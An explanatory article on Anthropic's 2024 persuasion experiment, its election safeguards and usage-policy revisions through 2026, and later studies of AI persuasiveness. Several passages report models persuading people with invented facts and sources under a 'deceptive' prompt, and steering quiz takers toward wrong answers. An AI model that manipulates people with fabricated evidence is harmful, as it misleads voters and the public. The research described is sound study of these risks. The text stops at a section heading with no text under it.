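# Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study and election safeguards

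## What did Anthropic publish on persuasion and elections in 2024?

Anthropic is an American company that researches AI safety and develops Claude, a family of large language models. The public can talk to Claude on the Claude.ai website and app. Developers and businesses build it into their own software through an API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive a reply.

In 2024 voters went to the polls in the United States, India, the European Union and many other places, and it was the first major election year in which Claude was available. Anthropic published five pieces that year on AI and political opinion. One reported an experiment on persuasion and four dealt with election safeguards:

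- **16 February:** Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) was the plan for the year, with a ban on campaign use, a testing programme and a link to voting information.
- **9 April:** *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and five colleagues at Anthropic, was the experiment. Its main finding was that Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, wrote arguments about as persuasive as those of human writers.
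- **6 June:** Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) was a detailed account of the test methods, and came with some of the test questions for others to use.
- **8 October:** Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) was a summary of the rules and safeguards four weeks before the US vote, with new detail on enforcement.
- **12 December:** Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) was a review of the year. It added the first election data from Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into summarised topic groups so that staff can study use in aggregate.

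Anthropic returned to the subject before the November 2026 US midterms, publishing *An update on our election safeguards* in April that year and *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* in October.

### Why Anthropic studied persuasion

Durmus and her colleagues gave two reasons for the experiment. First, persuasion is a general skill that companies use to sell products, healthcare providers use to encourage better habits, and politicians use to win votes. Testing a model's persuasiveness can therefore serve as a proxy for how well it matches human skill in an important field. Second, they worried about misuse, because a persuasive model might help someone produce disinformation or talk people into acting against their own interests.

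The experiment bears more directly on the first reason than on the second. It measured how much readers' opinions changed after they read short arguments on policy questions that few people had settled views about, such as the ethics of space exploration. It did not involve candidates or parties. Anthropic said that studying disinformation in the real world might require running AI-written campaigns on an unsuspecting public, which it considered too dangerous and unethical to try. Any link between the experiment's results and harm in an election is therefore an inference.

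At the end of the study, the researchers list what keeps Claude from being used for harmful persuasion, including Anthropic's bans on spam, coordinated fake accounts, passing off Claude's text as human writing, and political campaigning and lobbying. They write that persuasive AI "could pose an especially high risk" in politics. They refer readers to the company's election posts, including the February plan, for the extra precautions it meant to take there with a model that argues as well as a person.

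### The three parts of the election programme

Anthropic had begun its work on elections in July 2023. The February post divided that work into setting and enforcing rules, testing the models, and giving voters accurate information.

Anthropic tested whether a model might give a well-meaning voter a wrong or outdated answer, or might help a hostile user with something like voter suppression. Outside experts ask the model ordinary questions, then increasingly hostile ones, and compare its answers with the company's policies, a process Anthropic calls Policy Vulnerability Testing. One partner was Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. Because experts can write only a limited number of questions by hand, Anthropic added automated evaluations, in which a language model writes hundreds more based on a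 handful of theirs. The automated evaluations covered factual accuracy, equal treatment of candidates and parties, and refusal of harmful requests.

Voting information posed a different problem, which came from how language models work. A model learns from a fixed body of text that ends at a date called its *knowledge cutoff*. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Anthropic's model could not give the new dates because its training data ran only to April, and people who asked about them risked a confusing reply. Models also sometimes state falsehoods fluently, a fault known as hallucination. Anthropic concluded in February that such errors would be unacceptable on election questions and that it should guide people to other sources.

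Anthropic did this mainly with the election banner, a pop-up on Claude.ai. When software detects that someone may be asking how or where to vote, the banner offers a link to an official or nonpartisan source. For Americans, the link went to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works. In May 2024, after Claude became available in Europe, Anthropic added a banner for EU users that linked to the European Parliament's elections site.

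The company also changed the *system prompt*, the instructions placed before every conversation on Claude.ai. By June 2024 it included the date of Claude's last knowledge update, August 2023, and an instruction to answer as a well-informed person in that month would. Changing a system prompt is quick because it requires no retraining. People who use Claude through the API, in another company's app, do not automatically get either measure, because the banner is part of Claude.ai and developers write their own system prompts.

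### What the rules prohibited

In early 2024, Anthropic's rules on political use were in its Acceptable Use Policy, which it soon renamed the Usage Policy. The policy banned using Claude for political campaigning or lobbying. Candidates could not use it to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and no one could use it for targeted political campaigns. In its February post, Anthropic described this approach as caution towards a new technology.

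Anthropic rewrote these rules in May 2024, and the new wording took effect on 6 June. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) has a section headed "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections", under which users may not:

- promote a candidate, party, issue or position, which includes asking for votes, donations or public support;
- lobby officials or legislators, or try to sway public opinion on specific legislation;
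- run campaigns that use false or misleading information to discredit people or institutions;
- disrupt an election, for example by targeting voting machines or obstructing the count or its certification;
- produce false information about election law, candidates or how to vote, or discourage people from taking part.

Anthropic gave somewhat different accounts of what the revision changed. In a note added to the February post on 28 May, it presented the revision as a clearer definition of lobbying and campaigning, both of which it already prohibited. In the December review, it described an expansion to cover influence campaigns, voter targeting, impersonation and election interference. The June text supports most of that list, with impersonation in a neighbouring section on misinformation. Its elections section has no separate line on voter targeting but hardly needed one, because a ban on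 using Claude to promote a candidate already covered promoting that candidate to selected voters.

The first two items on the list covered truthful advocacy as well as lies, so a charity drafting an honest letter to a legislator about a bill would have broken the rules. On a literal reading, they also covered the kind of text at the centre of the persuasion study, in which Claude argued for claims such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated". Anthropic could generate such arguments for research, but a customer could not generate and publish them to win support for regulation.

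In its October summary, Anthropic listed Claude's text-only output among its policies because it ruled out deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The June text allowed Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate.

### How enforcement works

Anthropic first screens for breaches of the policy with a version of Claude that it has fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples) to recognise them. In June 2024, Anthropic said this model checks both the user's prompt and Claude's reply against the policy in real time. Depending on the result, the system responds automatically or staff take action. Staff also audit suspicious prompts by hand, and when Anthropic rewrites the policy, it retrains the model to match.

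A user who breaks the rules normally gets a warning first. Anthropic suspends users only in extreme cases, and only after people have reviewed the case, because the software can mistake innocent use for abuse. The December review mentions bans for repeat offenders.

Anthropic's enforcement depends on how people access Claude. The October post lists changes to prompts on Claude.ai and audits of how customers use the API. When customers get the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, Anthropic works with those companies to find abuse.

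Much of this effort targets *influence operations*, Anthropic's term for organised attempts to sway public opinion or a political result through deceit, whether by inventing personas, making up content, or making a message look more popular than it is. These are harder to catch than a single bad request because each post or comment may look harmless on its own. By 2026 the company had a threat intelligence team that investigated coordinated abuse, alongside the automated checks.

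### From a ban on campaigning to a ban on deception

The blanket ban on campaigning lasted until 15 September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August, explains why it ended. The company still thought the broad prohibition had been appropriate while the effects of AI-written content on democracy were unknown, and it still regarded those risks as serious. But users had complained that the rule also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy prohibited uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved voter and campaign targeting.

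The tests changed accordingly. For its April 2026 post, Anthropic wrote 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and checked whether Claude refused the harmful requests and helped with the rest. Its examples of legitimate requests include creating campaign content, which its rules prohibited in 2024. Claude was now expected to help with a request it should previously have refused, so scores from the two periods measure compliance with different rules.

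The 2025 rule also seems harder to enforce. Software can often tell from the text alone that a user wants a speech for a candidate, but the rule depends on whether the user will post that speech under many false names, which usually isn't visible in the conversation.

Anthropic revised the policy again in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), dated 8 October, reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The existing policy already prohibited this, in rules scattered over several sections. The company gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns, which applies to commercial deception as well as political. In the current text of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a shorter elections section prohibits, among other things:

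- mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin;
- content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or election authority;
- false information about candidates or voting;
- the use of deception or intimidation to keep people from voting.

The wording appears to allow chatbots that speak for a candidate with the candidate's approval, which the February 2024 rules excluded, as long as users know they are talking to an AI.

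Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the latest version also dropped the 2025 ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic still forbids violations of privacy law and the misuse of private information. But a campaign that holds its voter data lawfully and uses Claude to write truthful messages tailored to each voter now seems to be allowed, a considerable change from the company's position in 2024. Enforcement, meanwhile, became stricter. Anthropic may now act if it suspects a violation, with a warning as the mildest option, whereas the 2024 and 2025 texts allowed it to restrict an account if it learned of one.

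These changes took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, so the explicit ban on voter targeting was still in force during the campaign. OpenAI's rules for that election were stricter on paper. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI's formal policy still ruled out any use for political campaigning, although its election statement prohibited only campaign messaging at scale and suggested that the company was open to other uses by campaigns.

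## How did Anthropic measure persuasiveness, and what did it find?

Anthropic's April 2024 experiment compared arguments by human writers with arguments by five Claude models. Readers rated their support for a claim before and after reading one argument for it.

Two groups had already made similar comparisons with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Bai and colleagues tested it against human writers on six controversial issues, including smoking bans and controls on assault weapons. Goldstein and colleagues tested it against existing human propaganda on six statements. Both groups found GPT-3's text about as persuasive as the human text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 4,116 participants for Goldstein's experiment and two comparisons by Bai's group, one with 600 participants and one with 1,008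 that used the later GPT-3.5. Anthropic wanted to cover more claims and less divisive topics. It also wanted to know whether larger and more capable models are more persuasive, which neither group had focused on.

### Claims, writers and prompts

The researchers chose 28 topics, such as online content moderation and the proper use of AI-generated content. They expected people to be easier to persuade on these topics than on familiar, polarised issues, because these topics had received less public debate. They wrote one claim supporting and one claim opposing each topic, for a total of 56 claims.

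Anthropic then randomly assigned three participants to each claim and asked each participant to write a persuasive message of about 250 words, using any style or approach. It told them that other participants would judge their messages and that the most persuasive writer would receive a bonus.

The five models came from two classes. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku were "compact" models, which are smaller, faster and cheaper to run. Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were "frontier" models, the larger and more capable class. Each model wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Because models respond differently to different instructions, the researchers used four prompts:

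- **Compelling case:** write an argument that would win over someone undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- **Expert role:** act as an expert persuasive writer and combine appeals to emotion, logic and credibility.
- **Logical reasoning:** justify the position with convincing logic.
- **Deceptive:** write a compelling argument, with freedom to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

### From ratings to a score

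Readers rated each claim on a scale from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). An argument's persuasiveness score is the reader's final rating minus the initial one, so a move from 4 to 5 scores +1 and a drop from 4 to 3 scores −1.

Three people read each argument, and the researchers averaged their shifts in opinion to score it. Shifts of +1, 0 and +1, for example, gave a score of 0.67. The researchers then averaged the scores of all the human-written arguments to get one figure for people, and did the same for each model, combining its arguments from all four prompts.

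The score for any single argument is rough because only three people read each one, and one reader can change the score by a third of a point or more. Anthropic published two arguments for regulating emotional AI companions that had tied. Claude 3 Opus, using the logical reasoning prompt, wrote about the risks of unhealthy dependence and social withdrawal, while the human writer focused on the artificial stimulation of attachment hormones. That tie could easily be chance, but the averages for each source are much more reliable.

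The study also had a control to estimate how much ratings would change because of inattention or random noise. Readers rated indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, before and after reading Claude 2's arguments against them.

### How many ratings lie behind the results

Anthropic reported 3,832 participants. The text of its post does not break the ratings down by source, so the breakdown below is reconstructed from the study's design. The reconstruction assumes that each model wrote one argument per claim for each prompt, and it leaves out the control.

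| Source | Arguments per claim | Arguments in total | Ratings (three per argument) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 3 | 168 | 504 |
| Each Claude model | 4 | 224 | 672 |
| All five models | 20 | 1,120 | 3,360 |
| Humans and models | 23 | 1,288 | 3,864 |

Anthropic released its data, so readers can check this total. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,939 rows, each with one reader's two ratings. That is 75 more than the reconstruction.

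The control probably accounts for most of the extra rows. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,882 rows of the same data, 57 fewer than the full count. *ToMAP* (2025), a paper on training models to persuade, lists 75 items from the dataset. If those items are distinct claims, 19 are in addition to the 56 policy claims and could be the indisputable facts. With three readers each, those 19 would produce exactly 57 rows. This is an inference from matching numbers, and it leaves 18 rows unexplained, equivalent to six more arguments with three readers each, which would hardly affect the results.

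The study collected about 3,900 ratings from 3,832 people, so most readers can have rated only one argument. It therefore compared different groups of readers, and nobody had to choose between a human argument and a model's. This design kept readers from guessing at the comparison and adjusting their answers to it, but differences between the groups add noise to the averages.

### The results

The human arguments had the highest average score. Claude 3 Opus came next, and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the two. Claude Instant 1.2 scored lowest.

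Within each class, every newer model scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Haiku outscored Claude Instant 1.2 among the compact models, and among the frontier models the scores rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. The control score was close to zero.

Anthropic showed the averages in a bar chart but did not state them in the text. The chart's error bars extend one standard error on each side, which is narrower than the 95% interval many studies use. A standard error measures how much an average would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new readers.

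Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point. So even the best arguments seem to have worked by moving some people one point along the scale, and few readers switched from opposition to support.

The prompt also affected persuasiveness, though not in the same way for every model. Arguments built on logic and evidence did better than those built on rhetoric and emotion, and the deceptive prompt worked best overall. Anthropic suggested that people may not check the information they are given, and saw a possible link between persuasive models and the spread of misinformation. The deceptive prompt's success is probably the study's most worrying result for elections, but it is hard to interpret precisely because the study compared four prompts, and Anthropic did not report how many false statements the deceptive arguments contained or whether the other prompts also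 produced some.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Anthropic summarised its main result by calling Claude 3 Opus "roughly as persuasive as humans". Axios dropped the "roughly" in its headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024). The statistics support a weaker claim than either of these.

The researchers ran a t-test on each pair of sources. A t-test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the two sources were equally persuasive. Researchers usually call the gap significant if that figure is below 5%. If the gap isn't significant, the sources may be equally persuasive, or they may differ by too little for the study to detect.

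The 소smallest difference the study could reliably detect depends on the number of ratings and how widely readers' scores vary. If we assume a standard deviation of 1 point, then with 504 ratings for human arguments and 672 for Claude 3 Opus, the standard error of the gap is √(1/504 + 1/672), or about 0.059 points. An observed gap has to be roughly twice that, about 0.12 points, to be statistically significant. If human arguments really were 0.12 points more persuasive, a study of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The real difference would need to be about 0.17 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

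The assumed standard deviation seems about right, or slightly high. Labruna and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a reader's final rating from the initial rating and scores for the argument's rhetoric, with a typical error of 0.82 points. The real spread in readers' shifts is probably similar or a little larger. A standard deviation of 0.82 would lower the threshold from 0.12 points to just under 0.10.

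The threshold also rises with the number of comparisons. Six sources make 15 possible pairs, so a few may look significant by luck. Anthropic corrected for this with a method called False Discovery Rate, which sets a stricter standard. The threshold would rise further if readers of the same argument react alike, because 672 ratings would then carry less information than 672 unrelated ones.

A gap of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale can matter here because most readers in this study moved by only 0 or 1. If the average shift were half a point, a gap of 0.12 would make one source about a quarter more persuasive than the other. To show that Claude and the human writers were equally persuasive for practical purposes, the researchers would have had to name a gap too small to matter and then show that the true gap was probably smaller. Anthropic did not report such a test. Its data are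 compatible with equal persuasiveness, a modest human advantage, and possibly a slight advantage for Claude. A small human advantage is the best single guess because the human average was higher.

### Weaknesses in the comparison with people

Each model's figure is an average over four prompts, so it probably understates what a determined user could achieve by finding the prompt that works best and using only that. But a quarter of each model's ratings are for arguments written under a deceptive prompt, which explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. That prompt did best overall, so leaving it out would lower the average across the models. Claude 3 Opus might then have fallen further behind the human writers, although the effect of the prompts varied by model.

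The human writers received neither such permission nor an instruction to be truthful. Comparing their arguments with those from one honest prompt at a time would have been fairer. On the reconstructed numbers, though, each prompt has only 168 ratings per model, so a gap with the human arguments would need to be about 0.17 points to reach significance.

The human arguments also came from paid participants who may have had no training in persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that experts might outperform both its writers and its models, but pointed out that this would not affect the comparison among the models.

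The rating scale may also have hidden some differences. A reader who starts at 7 cannot go higher. Gong and colleagues found that 97% of readers who began with the strongest agreement stayed there, as did 74.4% of those who began with the strongest disagreement. Their unchanged ratings add zeros to every source's average, which pulls the averages together. Anthropic raised a related problem called anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first answer. Both effects make it harder to tell a good argument from a slightly better one, so a finding of "no significant difference" becomes more likely.

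An average can also hide differences in how arguments persuade. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a later experiment with a similar score, whether AI or human arguments were more persuasive depended on the measure, because AI arguments moved readers in the intended direction more often but human arguments sometimes moved them much further.

### What the control leaves open

The near-zero control score is good evidence that readers were not clicking at random, but weaker evidence that they had changed their minds about the policy claims. Anthropic noted that some participants may have reported larger shifts because they thought the researchers expected them. Someone who wants to be helpful can easily raise a rating on the ethics of space exploration from 4 to 5, but is unlikely to pretend to doubt the freezing point of water, so the control would not detect this behavior.

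A different design reduces this problem. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) asked participants for their opinion only once and compared those who had just read a message with those who had read nothing. Participants had no earlier answer to change, so it was less obvious what a cooperative answer would be.

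Participants' desire to please the researchers probably affected their responses to human-written and model-written arguments about equally. It is therefore more of a reason to doubt the size of the opinion shifts than the ranking of the sources.

### Was it size or generation?

Anthropic described a general trend: "as models get larger and more capable, they become more persuasive." Newer Claude models scored higher than older ones in the same class, but the results do not show why. Anthropic had not disclosed the models' sizes, and a new generation usually brings new training data and methods as well as any change in size. The comparison between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus comes closest to testing the effect of size, because both belong to the same generation. But their training may also have differed, and one pair of models cannot establish a trend.

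Training alone can make a large difference to a model's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from a tenfold increase in scale.

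Hackenburg's group addressed the problem by fine-tuning a range of openly available models of known size in the same way, leaving size as the main difference within each model family.

### Other limits that Anthropic listed

Anthropic acknowledged that its laboratory setting was far from ordinary life. People form opinions through experience, friends and sources they trust, and reading a single text in a survey reproduces little of that. Readers may also differ in what convinces them, and a self-reported number may miss much of their reaction. All the texts were in English, on topics mainly relevant to the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

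The study also left out some ways people would use a model to persuade. Readers saw one argument and could not reply. Anthropic thought this was a reasonable model of social media, where people often read a single post, but it also thought a conversation might be more persuasive and said it was already studying that. The study did not test arguments that Claude drafted and a person then edited, which might have been more persuasive than either the human or the model texts.

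The researchers also did not follow up with readers, so they could not say whether the new opinions lasted or whether anyone acted on them. They thought it unlikely that one short argument on a topic of this kind would change what people do. This lack of follow-up is a serious gap for elections, because no one knows how many votes a one-point shift on a survey scale would change.

Finally, Anthropic tried replacing the human readers with models. It had models generate claims and arguments and then measured how the models' stated views shifted, but the scores did not correlate well with human judgements. The researchers suggested that models may favour their own writing, agree with whatever argument they are shown, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

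Later studies of the same data had similar problems. When Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each argument was persuasive, it said yes to almost all of them, but only about a third of those had moved their reader by more than a point. Labruna and colleagues found that models consistently predicted a rise in the reader's rating until told in the prompt that ratings could also fall. More automated tests have since appeared, but they still disagree. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine of them on the same fifteen models and found an average correlation of only 0.25 between their rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

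## How was the persuasion result received, and has it held up?

Journalists in April 2024 mostly repeated Anthropic's main result, sometimes in stronger terms. Axios overstated it in the headline, but its article pointed out that Anthropic had chosen less polarised issues. It wrote that, in an election year, nobody yet had a clear idea of how chatbots might affect the most contentious debates. Tom's Guide used a more careful headline, *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human*, but predicted that the next generation of models would be better than people at changing minds. MediaPost's *Persuade Me* reported the result to readers in advertising.

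Researchers responded mainly in later papers, and not always accurately. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, cite the study as evidence of progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although Anthropic tested only Claude models. Moure and Strauss (2025), in *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, criticized the field in general, calling most research on AI persuasiveness "itself unpersuasive" because it relied on simulations or on small groups of people in contrived settings. Anthropic's sample was not small, but the company had acknowledged that the study's setting was artificial.

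### What others did with the data

Anthropic's release of its claims, arguments and ratings has probably been as useful to researchers as the findings. Labruna and colleagues used the data in January 2026, partly because it was published after the training cutoff of the models they used, so those models could not have memorised the answers. They had language models score each argument for six rhetorical strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or distracting the reader, and used the scores to train a small network to predict readers' ratings. Asking a language model to predict the final rating directly gave a typical error of about 1.5 points, nearly twice the network's. Some of the network's advantage may have come from training on real ratings, since any network trained that way would learn that most readers barely change their ratings.

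Gong and colleagues looked for wording that distinguished successful arguments. In Anthropic's data, language suggesting authority and credibility stood out, while connecting words and other signs of explicit reasoning did not help. Even their best classifier was right in only 53% of cases, whereas always guessing "not persuaded" would have been right in about two-thirds. The wording of these arguments seems to be a poor predictor of which readers will change their minds.

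### Do larger models persuade better?

Anthropic had reported that larger, more capable models were more persuasive. On the day it published, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) began collecting data for an independent test of that claim, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They recruited 25,982 US adults and covered ten political issues, including border restrictions and abolishing the electoral college. Most participants read a short message written by one of 24 models, which included Claude 3 Opus. Twenty-two of the models were open, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

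A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. On the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, whether from 0.7 billion to 7 billion parameters or from 7 billion to 70 billion. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers' explanation was that small models often failed at the basics: they wrote incoherently, drifted off topic or argued for the wrong side. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores on these points, so larger models would have little room to improve. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and advised treating it with caution.

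The experiment also supports Anthropic's comparison with people. None of the models significantly outperformed the human messages, which were written by researchers and had already worked in an earlier experiment. Claude 3 Opus was therefore about as persuasive as the human writers on more familiar political issues, and those writers were probably better than Anthropic's paid participants.

By 2025 research had moved from single messages to conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 issues. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added an estimated 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. In one post-training method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve draft replies would be most convincing, and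 the system sent that one. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

Changes in training could therefore explain much of the rise in persuasiveness that Anthropic found between Claude generations. A small group could also make a modest open model persuasive.

### Does lying help?

Anthropic's most persuasive prompt was the one that let Claude invent facts and sources. In the levers experiments, too, the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to reduce accuracy. Models persuaded best when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, and 81% of the claims were accurate overall. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 78% under most prompts but 62% when the researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence.

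Yet Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use information in the ordinary way. Its measured effect was 0.7 points lower with made-up information, a difference that could easily be chance.

The two findings may be compatible. Anthropic's other three prompts did not ask for facts or figures, so the freedom to invent statistics probably led Claude to include more of them. In the Llama comparison, the baseline prompt already required facts. If this explains the difference, readers in both studies responded to specific claims, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. The evidence for this is thin, because the instruction to fabricate raised Llama's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

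### Polarised issues

Anthropic expected people to be harder to persuade on familiar, divisive questions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested two such questions in experiments with 19,145 people: whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15, and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants chatted with a model, others watched a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and a control group saw nothing political.

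On tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against the increase and shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues. The second experiment used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

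Polarised opinions can therefore move, at least briefly. The comparison with advertising is less informative about the quality of the arguments, because the chatbots had far more time to make their case. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted seven turns and contained 614 words from the model. Chen and colleagues also found that instructing models to use information slightly increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4 but cut that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7.

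### Claude against paid persuaders

Participants in Anthropic's study could not reply to the arguments they read, and they had nothing to lose by giving a careless or obliging rating. Liu and colleagues changed both conditions. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Of these people, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

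Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and human advice 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Their accuracy was lower when someone argued for the wrong answer, at 62.4% with human persuaders and 55.1% with Claude, though most people still resisted false advice. Because quiz takers made real choices with money at stake, a wish to please the researchers is a much weaker explanation for these results than for the ratings in Anthropic's study.

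Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, then lost roughly one point per question while they stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A similar experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Anthropic's experiment could not detect this kind of learning because each reader saw only one argument.

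The result for a second model, the Chinese open model DeepSeek v3, was weaker. It was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, although it was better at promoting wrong answers. The researchers had to compare it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the question types that both experiments shared, so this comparison is less reliable.

Anthropic said in 2024 that it was extending its persuasion work to dialogue. It is unclear whether the company published the results. Outside researchers ran the experiments described here, which supply much of the missing evidence on dialogue.

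### Experts and real money

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with trained persuaders, whom Anthropic had not recruited, in a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 and others from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine, and rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

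The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a £1,000 prize. The tournament winners in the table below were roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 members of the public who competed over four rounds. Effects are in points relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
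|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at points in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

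The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and tied with them, when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims also closely tracked persuasiveness across the different groups of people and models. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much material it could deliver, which may explain why Claude 3 Opus had no such lead in 2024, when people and models both wrote about 250 words.

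Accuracy mattered little here too, as true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Anthropic's suggestion that readers may accept invented evidence without question looks well founded.

In the final experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The researchers were comparing these increases, not the total raised, when they described Claude as more than three times as effective. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6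 pence, but Claude's effect was clearly larger. All of this took place in text, which suits a language model, and canvassers and debaters might do better in speech or face to face.

### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The combined difference was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g). This agrees with Anthropic's 2024 result but seems to conflict with the experiments on quiz takers and debaters.

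Much of the conflict comes from which studies the average includes. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve comparisons used single messages written by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The analysis also includes the quiz experiment, where Claude's lead works out to nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would do in conversation. No single factor was significant when tested alone, so the analysis could not establish which differences mattered most.

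Anthropic's experiment is not among the seven, probably because the company published it on its own website, while the search covered academic databases and preprint servers. Including it would probably have changed little, because it too found that single messages from AI and from humans were about equally persuasive.

### Do the effects last?

Anthropic did not follow up with its readers, but later researchers did. In the levers experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that could not be distinguished from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The remaining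 1.9 points are some evidence of real persuasion, because people who had only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep their new answers for so long.

For an election, the timing and number of conversations may matter as much as the model's skill. Participants in these experiments were paid, and the policy conversations in Hackenburg's experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the real-world impact as uncertain because it is not known how many people would choose to have such long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

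## Did the election safeguards work?

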